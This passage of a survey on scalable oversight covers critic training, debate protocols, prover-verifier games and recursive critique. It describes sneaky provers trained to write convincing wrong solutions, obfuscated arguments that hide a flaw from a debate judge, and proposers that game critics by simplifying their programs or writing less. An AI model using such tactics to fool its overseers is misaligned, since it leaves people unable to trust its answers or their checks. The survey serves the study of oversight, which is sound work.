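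False verdicts can mislead a human reviewer even when the proposer ignores them. CTRL also stops revising once the critic judges a program correct, so a wrong verdict can leave a bug in place or lead the proposer to break a working program.

### Training the verdict first and the advice second

Critique-RL, the method of Xi and colleagues, rewards the verdict in one stage of training and adds a reward for the revision in the next. The critic maximises the average of

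Stage 1: r_verdict − β × drift from the fine-tuned critic  
Stage 2: R(y′) + β₁ × r_verdict − β₂ × drift from the stage 1 critic

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the critic's probabilities for its possible outputs have moved. The penalty in stage 2 discourages the critic from losing the judgement it learned in stage 1. Both stages use a ground-truth answer key to check the first answer, and stage 2 also uses it to check the revision. The critic has no access to the key after training.

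How well stage 2 discourages false verdicts depends on the weight β₁. Suppose β₁ is 0.2 and we ignore drift. In the group of four critiques above, the true verdicts then earn 1.2 each, the harmless false verdict earns 1.0 and the harmful one earns 0. The average is 0.85, so training still reinforces the harmless false verdict, though less than the true ones. If β₁ is 0.9, the true verdicts earn 1.9 each and the average rises to 1.2. The harmless false verdict still earns 1.0, which is now below average, so training makes both false verdicts less likely. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, so it is hard to know how strong this correction was in the experiments.

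The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each proposer to answer questions and revise its answers after critiques, then kept it fixed. The critic started from the same base model and learned from 6,000 example critiques before the two stages of reinforcement learning. The training problems came from MATH, GSM8K and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). To see whether the critic could handle unfamiliar tasks, the researchers tested it on SVAMP (simple word problems) and TheoremQA (university-level science and mathematics). The table shows the 7-billion-parameter proposer's accuracy, measured after revision when there was a critic.

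| Test | No critic | Fine-tuned critic | Revision reward only (CTRL) | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| AQuA | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| SVAMP | 80.3 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 89.7 |
| TheoremQA | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 21.4 |

Critique-RL scored an average of 9.0 points higher than using no critic on the three tasks it trained on, and 5.7 points higher on the other two. On MATH, its critic judged 85.2% of answers correctly, compared with 71.4% for the critic trained only on revisions.

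The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, using the smaller model, to see which mattered. On MATH, the full method reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 47.6% without stage 1 and 45.9% without stage 2. Keeping both stages but removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from stage 2 gave 47.3%, and verdict accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.7%. These results support rewarding both abilities, but they are weaker evidence for the order of the stages. A critic that skipped stage 1 still judged 79.7% of answers correctly, because stage 2 includes a reward for the verdict. Several of the differences are only about one percentage point, and the paper reports the best result from each training run.

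A critique and a revision also use computation that could instead generate more answers, which was one of Huang and colleagues' objections to self-correction. Xi and colleagues compared their method, Critique-RL, with a 7-billion-parameter proposer that they had trained directly by reinforcement learning on MATH. The proposer scored 49.8% with one answer and 56.8% with a majority vote over twelve. Critique-RL scored higher, at 58.4%, with one answer, one critique and one revision.

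The critic helped stronger proposers less. When the 7-billion-parameter critic commented on a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to 500 problems from MATH, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3%. When the proposer was a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 21.6% to 30.4%, but a critic trained only with fine-tuning raised it to 29.8%. In the same test, accuracy at judging whether answers were right rose from 24.4% to 51.1%, which the researchers present as a major improvement. A critic that called every answer wrong would have scored about 78%, because that share of the first answers were wrong.

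Neither stage checks the critic's reasons, so a critic can earn r_verdict by calling an incorrect proof incorrect while blaming a sound step. Catching this requires meta-verification. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o review 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and it rated 93.3% of them high quality, but critiques that worked are the least likely to contain false objections.

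### Rewarding a fault that a test confirms

Wu and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC), requires the critic to identify one specific failure that a verifier separate from both models can check. For code, the critic writes an input that it predicts will break the program. For a short biography, it picks out a factual claim that it predicts is false.

The approach suits answers that have to meet many requirements at once. Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if answer y meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct only if the lowest value of R over all the requirements is 1. Testing every requirement may be impossible, because a program can have endless possible inputs, so the critic searches for one that fails. Training aims for

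max over proposers, min over critics, of the average of R(x, y, c)

The critic's reward is 1 if its test is valid and the answer fails it, and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward is R(x, y, c). Suppose the averaging function lacks the empty-list check. If the critic proposes an empty list, the program crashes, so the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0. If the critic proposes a list of negative numbers, the program works, so the critic earns 0 and the proposer 1. The false objection that could earn full reward under CTRL therefore earns the critic 0 here.

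Both models learn by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The proposer trains on pairs of answers, one that passed the critic's test and one that failed, while the critic trains on pairs of tests, one that exposed a fault and one that didn't.

The validator, an outside check on the critic's claim, provides the ground truth. For biographies, the validator first confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic identified, since the critic could otherwise invent a false claim and collect the reward. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, the validator runs the critic's input through both the proposer's program and a reference program and compares the outputs. The training problems had no official solutions, so another model wrote the reference programs, which passed nearly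 all of the existing tests. This validator can be wrong in unusual cases. For example, if the reference program returned 0 for the average of an empty list, a proposer's program that returned None would count as a failure even though None is the better choice.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models to write biographies and scored them with FactScore, the share of stated facts that are correct. On eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.653 to 0.889. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 and made about 439,000 calls to the validator, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. These counts exclude the compute used to run and train the critic.

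The gains in programming were smaller. RLAC raised the average score of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model across a group of coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, and that of another from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on a fixed set of test cases for each problem gave 52.3 and 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 test cases during training, compared with about 7.9 million for the fixed sets.

Two further experiments on biographies show why the method needs a reliable validator and a critic that keeps learning. When the researchers replaced the validator's results with random labels, a 4-billion-parameter proposer scored slightly below its starting point. When they froze the critic, the proposer reached a FactScore of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached with a learning critic, but it did so by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with a learning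 critic.

A frozen critic also became less effective on code. Over three rounds, the share of its tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The proposer had learned to avoid the frozen critic's usual tests, sometimes by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

Even with a good validator, the proposer can earn the reward for a faulty answer if the critic doesn't produce a test that exposes the fault. RLAC also produces tests rather than advice on how to fix the answer, so it suits training a proposer better than guiding a revision.

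### Advice that a particular proposer can use

A short story can't be checked with unit tests, and even a good critique of it may not help the model that has to revise it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in creative writing and research reports. "Actor-conditioned" means that the value of a critique depends on the proposer that receives it.

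They first compared small and large critics on 1,000 writing tasks, keeping the draft and the proposer the same. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, consistently rated the larger critics' comments higher, by 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 10. But on average the proposers followed those comments no more closely, and the writing improved by at most 0.15 points more. Giving the same critique to a larger proposer had a much bigger effect, raising the score for following it by 1.0 to 1.8 points and the improvement in the writing by 0.3 to 0.6. A stronger model could have made some of that improvement without any critique.

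In one task, a martial-arts story had to make calligraphy central to its plot and themes. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the proposer made most of these changes. A 32-billion-parameter critic suggested coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher, 9.0 against 8.3, but the proposer adopted only fragments of it. The proposer scored 3.5 for following the larger critic's advice, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem and don't claim that smaller critics are better in general.

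These results make it hard to decide how much credit a critique deserves. If the reward is the quality of the revision, a critic can earn credit for improvements that the proposer would have made anyway. If the reward is the quality of the critique alone, the critic can earn credit for advice that the proposer can't carry out. Kim and colleagues' reward, TAISCORE, has the judge read the instruction, draft, critique and revision together and score four things:

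- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness
- whether the proposer followed it
- whether that aspect of the writing improved
- whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the instruction

The judge then gives an overall score T from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. The four scores guide the judge's reasoning, but T isn't a fixed sum of them. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the same proposer revises the draft once using each critique. GRPO compares the four values of T, so differences in the task, the draft or the proposer's ability don't affect the comparison.

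Before training the proposer, the researchers tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. A Qwen3 proposer with 8 billion parameters scored 72.3 on the writing tasks in WritingBench. Asking it to revise without a critique added 1.0 point, and giving it critiques written for other drafts added 0.6. Critiques that the TAISCORE critic wrote for the draft being revised added 2.8, so most of the gain came from advice about that particular draft. Critiques from the much larger gpt-oss-120B added 1.5.

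The full method alternates between training the critic and training the proposer. The critic learns from the current proposer's revisions, and the proposer then learns by DPO to prefer its successful revisions to its original drafts. This repeats for three rounds. The critic and proposer are separate models, although other methods train both roles on shared weights. The table shows the proposer's WritingBench score after training, when it writes without a critique.

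| Source of the critiques used in training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a critic | 75.4 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 75.2 |
| Critic rewarded for the improved revision | 75.6 |
| Critic trained once with TAISCORE | 76.0 |
| Critic and proposer trained in turn | 76.7 |

Alternating the updates scored 0.8 points higher than a single round of training on the same total number of examples. On research reports, the share of expected key points that the proposer covered rose from 75.2% to 76.1%. The quoted margins of error come from generating answers several times with the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

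A critic trained with a different proposer was still useful, but less so. The researchers trained critics for three proposers and used each critic to train the 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained for that model improved it by 3.6 points, while those trained for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved it by 2.8 and 2.3 points, respectively.

This training uses no ground truth. The gpt-oss-120B judge sets the critic's reward and also selects the revisions that the proposer learns from, though it doesn't see the critique when it selects them. To check whether the reward depended on the choice of judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions with the same instructions. Among pairs where neither judge gave a tie, both scored the same revision higher 77.9% of the time. This makes it less likely that the reward reflects a quirk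 of one judge, but both models could still give higher scores for the same superficial qualities.

As a more independent check, three human annotators compared final answers to 50 writing tasks without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred the proposer trained with a single round of TAISCORE to the original model on 42 tasks and preferred the original on 3. They preferred the version trained in alternating rounds to the single-round version on 36 tasks and preferred the single-round version on 5, with 8 ties.

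## How does a single critique extend into debate or into criticism of critiques?

RLAC rewarded a proposer for answers that survived the hardest test its critic could find, and a validator settled each dispute. Most questions have no such validator, so a judge has to weigh the answer against the criticism. Let J(x, y, c) be the score, from 0 to 1, that the judge gives answer y to question x after reading critique c. The critic tries to make this score as low as possible, and the proposer looks for the answer that keeps the highest score:

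max over y, min over c, of J(x, y, c)

Suppose the proposer can choose between two answers. One is wrong but persuasive, and the judge scores it 0.8 on its own and 0.3 after reading the strongest critique. The other is correct but harder to follow, and the strongest critique lowers its score only from 0.6 to 0.55. The table shows which answer training would favour in four situations.

| What the judge reads | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Training favours |
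|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.80 | 0.60 | Wrong answer |
| The answer and the strongest critique | 0.30 | 0.55 | Correct answer |
| The same, but the critic misses the flaw in the wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.55 | Wrong answer |
| The same, but the judge believes a false objection to the correct answer | 0.30 | 0.25 | Wrong answer |

The critic only has to find the flaw more than half the time. If it finds the flaw with probability p and otherwise leaves the score at 0.8, the wrong answer scores 0.8 − 0.5p on average, which is below 0.55 only if p is greater than one half. With a weaker critic, the proposer still does better by giving the wrong answer.

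The last row shows a different problem. This critic gets its reward by lowering the score, so a false objection that the judge accepts earns as much reward as a true one. The proposer therefore needs a chance to reply.

### Rebuttals and debate

Adding a rebuttal b gives the game a third move:

max over y, min over c, max over b, of J(x, y, c, b)

If the critic claims that the averaging function fails on negative numbers, the proposer can reply that it returns −3 for −2 and −4, which the judge can confirm. In the numerical example, this kind of reply might restore the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.55. The wrong answer stays at 0.3 if the proposer has no good reply to a real flaw. But a rebuttal can also mislead, so the critic needs a reply too, and so on.

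Irving and colleagues turned this sequence into a zero-sum game between two equal players. Both models state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. Neither has to defend an assigned side, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers say only experiments can confirm for a particular setting.

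In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service.

The debate follows one line of argument and leaves out other things relevant to the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the weather in Alaska. A player who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The possible arguments and replies form a huge tree, but if both players always choose their strongest move, a single path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to a novice who can't evaluate moves in the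 board game Go but can see who won a game between two experts.

### What each round adds

To estimate how far debate could expand the range of problems a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with H, a simple program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. The problems H can decide with each number of moves form a named class in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

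| Moves | Condition for the answer "yes" | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question q | P |
| One | Some x makes H accept (q, x) | NP |
| Two | Some x makes H accept (q, x, y) for every y | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | "Some" and "every" alternate | PSPACE |

NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers H can check when given the right evidence. In the two-move game, which is the max-min game with a judge who only accepts or rejects, the proposer needs an x that the judge accepts for every y. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Researchers generally believe that each of these classes is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

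Counting prime numbers shows how the extra rounds help. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if those two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, she splits it and gives counts in the same way, and after about 20 splits a single number remains. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

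But at every step, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, which may require him to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, while the judge's computing power is limited. It also assumes that the judge evaluates the final statement correctly, but a person may keep believing a false claim that fits their opinions. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

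In one experiment, an honest player and a liar played the game on images of handwritten digits, where near-optimal play was possible. They took turns revealing pixels to a small image classifier that acted as the judge, and both chose their pixels using a search procedure with full access to the judge. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but on only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to. Requiring an answer first helps the honest player because it stops the liar from changing its story to suit each reply.

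A long debate needn't take much of the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For any problem that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. This limit applies only to the judge, and the debaters may still have to do an impossible amount of work.

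### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this, which she called the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater breaks a false claim into many parts so that only one is wrong and nobody can work out which. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. When Bob challenges a range, she divides it again.

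Both players know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, so Alice's argument must have a flaw somewhere. Locating the flaw means finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for numbers of this size. Widely used encryption relies on this difficulty. If Alice divides each range into ten and the debate lasts six rounds, Bob has to guess correctly six times in a row, a chance of one in a million. In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but in many debates the judge has no such shortcut.

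In the max-min game, a critique exists that would lower the wrong answer's score to 0.3, but finding it takes more computation than the critic has, so the score stays at 0.8. More rounds don't help, because Alice can hide the flaw again in each one. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, arguments with flaws hidden this way also arose without prompting in Barnes's experiments, so debaters may discover them through training.

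*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by no longer dividing claims into smaller and smaller ones. In this 2023 paper, the debater arguing for the correct answer earns more on average even when both sides have limited computing power. But debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works, whereas debate was attractive because it required checking only one disputed line.

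### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim. Leaving aside a scaling factor, her reward for each such bet is

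s × (outcome − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, and s is +1 if Alice says it is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, the outcome is the human's verdict, 1 for true or 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws the outcome at random from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims. Bob therefore loses if his estimates contradict one another in a direction Alice predicted.

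In the prime number example, Bob knows that one of Alice's ten ranges contains the smaller factor, but not which. If each range is equally likely, he gives each statement "this range contains no factor" a probability of 0.9. Alice's obfuscation has made it impossible for her to find the factor too. If she picks a range and bets that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero, so she no longer benefits from the obfuscation.

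An honest Alice must still be able to win, and this is where the protocol needs its main condition. Suppose her argument is a chain of 100 correct steps, all of them necessary. Bob could claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the culprit. He would then give every step a probability of 0.99, which is almost right, while giving her conclusion a probability of zero. Alice could win only tiny bets against him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, then

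probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The chain of 100 steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly wrong. An argument from many pieces of evidence can have a much lower ρ. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To reverse the conclusion, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

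Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in her argument. If she can, and the argument is stable, she can earn at least a known payoff by being honest. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff, even when her argument is unstable or obfuscated. The stability requirement does limit which true claims Alice can defend. Many mathematical proofs are chains in which every step matters, and the protocol would reject them even if both players knew they were correct. The researchers suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for these parts of an argument.

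Other limits make the guarantee hard to use directly. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so the bound is useless for a round with a hundred studies. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The proof shows that this strategy exists by describing a calculation nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. Training would have to find the strategy some other way, and the paper reports no experiments with language models. A July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

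*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limits for the same class of problems. In this version, Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to challenge. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a modelling assumption, and that a majority would be enough to justify it. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing a false claim by challenging one of the 66 at random. He doesn't need to know where the flaws are, because a stable argument for a false conclusion must contain many of them. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one error would reverse the result, and Bob could win by pointing that out.

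If the argument has d levels, each with stability ρ, a random challenge exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so 300 debates would expose the claim about 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ (about 970,000) individual claims. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each question separately, and the honest strategy is best for each player whatever the other does.

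Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query. Progress on delicate arguments would therefore have to come from assumptions about how people make judgements, or from machine-checked proof. As with the earlier protocol, the guarantee covers what good players could achieve, not whether training produces such players.

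### Training answers to be easy to check

Debate adds arguments without changing the judge, whereas a prover-verifier game trains the judge together with a proposer that learns to write answers the judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. Their verifier was a small model that scored how convincing a solution was, without writing a critique. The prover, a much larger model, was prompted to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

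In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from provers trained in earlier rounds. They then trained the prover in both roles against the new verifier. Any solution that scored below the average of its batch got a reward of −1, whatever the role. A solution that scored above the average got a reward equal to its margin over the average if it was correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role, and a penalty of the same size otherwise.

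In the numerical example, the sneaky prover would search for the persuasive wrong answer that scores 0.8. The next verifier would train on that answer and learn to score it lower, so the judge's initial scores would improve without a critic. Unlike the max-min game, this game requires ground truth during training, to establish that the answer is wrong.

One sneaky solution from a late round concerned two flatmates sharing the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, where a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and gave each flatmate's share as $100 instead of $75. The other steps followed correctly. Solutions from early rounds had contained several obvious mistakes or irrelevant passages.

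To test whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. They compared the helpful prover with one trained only to get correct final answers. The correctness-only prover became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. As the game progressed, the helpful prover solved more problems and people judged its solutions more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and it was considerably more accurate than that model. It was still less accurate than the correctness-only prover, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

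The verifier also became harder to fool, as new sneaky provers generally needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced it. Larger verifiers took longer to fool. The game worked similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust and the solutions were again hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

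The sneaky role may be important for human readers. In a variant without roles, the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier, and each new verifier learned from the mistakes that had fooled the last one. The verifiers became more robust, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly. That result came from a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed, and all of the experiments used one relatively easy type of problem. The researchers also suggest that the tax could shrink if one model solved the problem freely and another rewrote its solution as a clear explanation.

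### Criticising the critique

A judge who can't assess an answer may also be unable to assess a critique of it. Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, addresses this by dividing up the evaluation. People first train models on tasks they can judge directly, then use those models as assistants to evaluate harder tasks. One assistant might test a large program while another checks it for security problems. People then use the resulting judgements to train a more capable model, which can help evaluate still harder tasks. Errors can accumulate because each level relies on the assistants trained below it.

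Recursive critique adds layers of review to the same question. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A critique is also an answer, so they propose that criticising a critique should be easier than writing one, and likewise at every further level. Unlike a debate judge, who must pick a winner, the reviewer can accept or reject both sides.

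In this protocol, two people each answer a question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both responses, comments on them and gives an answer. A second-order critic reads two such critiques as well as the original responses, and a third-order critic reads two second-order critiques and everything before them. "Accuracy" at each level means how often the critic's own final answer is correct, so the experiments don't directly measure whether the comments are valid.

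The researchers recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced at labelling data, and gave them five tasks of 64 multiple-choice questions each. On all five tasks, accuracy was higher for critiques than for responses, and higher again for second-order critiques. It rose further on the two tasks where the researchers added third-order critiques. The table shows the accuracy percentages for mathematics questions like those in the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam.

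| Stage | Average accuracy | Majority vote at equal effort | Copying the majority of earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 66.3 | 85.9 | – |
| Critique | 82.5 | 88.3 | 66.4 |
| Second-order critique | 90.6 | 91.2 | 81.3 |
| Third-order critique | 93.8 | 93.8 | 87.5 |

The voting column is the fairer comparison, because a third-order critique depends on six earlier pieces of work. Wen and colleagues count the total as roughly the effort of seven responses, and a majority vote among seven independent responses was right 85.9% of the time. The third-order critique beat that vote by about 8 percentage points, or five questions out of 64, compared with a 27-point gap between the averages. It beat a vote among second-order critiques by under 3 points.

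Across all five tasks, second-order critiques beat an equal-effort vote among responses by 1.6 to 8.8 points, but beat a vote among ordinary critiques by only 0 to 4 points. The evidence is therefore stronger for critiquing other people's answers than for critiquing their critiques. Reviewers became more confident at higher levels of critique, and on most tasks they also worked faster.

The researchers then asked the same people to judge work by AI models on questions too hard for most of these people. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the responses and the lower-order critiques, and people wrote only the final review. The tests were harder Gaokao mathematics questions and TEM4, an exam for English majors. The table gives the people's accuracy in percent.

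| Test and model | No AI material | Critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Accuracy fell at the third order in three of the four settings. The declines are small enough that a few questions could account for them, but they don't support the idea that each further level makes judgement easier. Most of the improvement came as soon as people could read the models' answers, which were more accurate than their own. People still scored higher than the AI work they were reviewing in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than 9 points.

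With models at every level, critiques of any order struggled to beat the first responses across a range of models and tests. On difficult mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-14B improved slightly at each level, from 31.7% to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9%. On difficult science questions, Gemma 2 9B rose from 19.7% to 24.4% with one critique and then fell to 22.6%. These are small models from 2024, and the researchers prompted them without training them for the task. Researchers have since trained models specifically for meta-verification.

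The AI experiments also show that Qwen2.5-14B mostly repeated whatever the earlier answers agreed on. When both responses were right, its critique gave the right answer 98.4% of the time, and when both were wrong, 1.1% of the time. When one was right and one wrong, it chose correctly in 55.5% of cases, little better than chance. At the third order, with two conflicting second-order critiques to read, it chose correctly in 52.3% of cases.

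People did more than that, but agreement among earlier answers could still explain much of their improvement. In the Gaokao results, a reviewer who simply copied the majority of the six earlier answers would have scored 87.5% at the third order. This strategy gains 21 points from the first critique to the third-order one only because there are more and better answers to copy. The real reviewers scored about 6 points higher, so they contributed some judgement of their own. But they might have done as well after reading six independent solutions and no critiques. Wen and colleagues counted votes among independent responses but never gave a reviewer six to read, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of criticising critiques from the benefit of seeing more worked answers.

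## Does a critic help a weaker judge, and does the help survive optimisation?

A critique can point out a fault that a weaker judge would have missed. In 2026 several research groups measured how often this improves the judge's verdict. Some also tested whether a proposer trained to win the judge's approval becomes more accurate or only more convincing, since a judge that is reliable on ordinary answers can still be fooled by answers from such a proposer.

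Early tests of debate mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The judge often couldn't see the passage, so debaters could help just by quoting it. In this setting, Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge saw everything, and found smaller and less consistent gains. In the same year, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against copies of themselves, a method called self-play, and the judge's accuracy improved. But their debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether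 training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### When a critic improves the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid no information from the judge. The proposer wrote a program or solved a puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the result was correct. A copy of the proposer acted as critic. It first decided whether it agreed with the answer, and then the proposer and critic gave two rounds of speeches. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and no critic replies. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

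They scored the judge with macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts nearly everything. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that receive the verdict. The same definitions apply to "incorrect". Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)  
macro-F1 = (F1 for "correct" + F1 for "incorrect") / 2

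Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375, or 37.5 points.

The table shows how many more points of macro-F1 the judge scored with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some of its own checking, according to a review of the transcripts.

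| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

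The first three gains are statistically significant, although the puzzle results are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the Claude pair runs from about 6 to 26 points). The last two results are compatible with no effect. In the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often. This matters for training because a judge that accepts a wrong answer rewards the proposer for it.

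One might expect a critic to help wherever there is a generation-verification gap, and all five proposers had one. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves but judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly. The gap didn't predict which pairs would benefit, because it compares two abilities of the same model and leaves out the judge, which can also check answers. A more informative measure was

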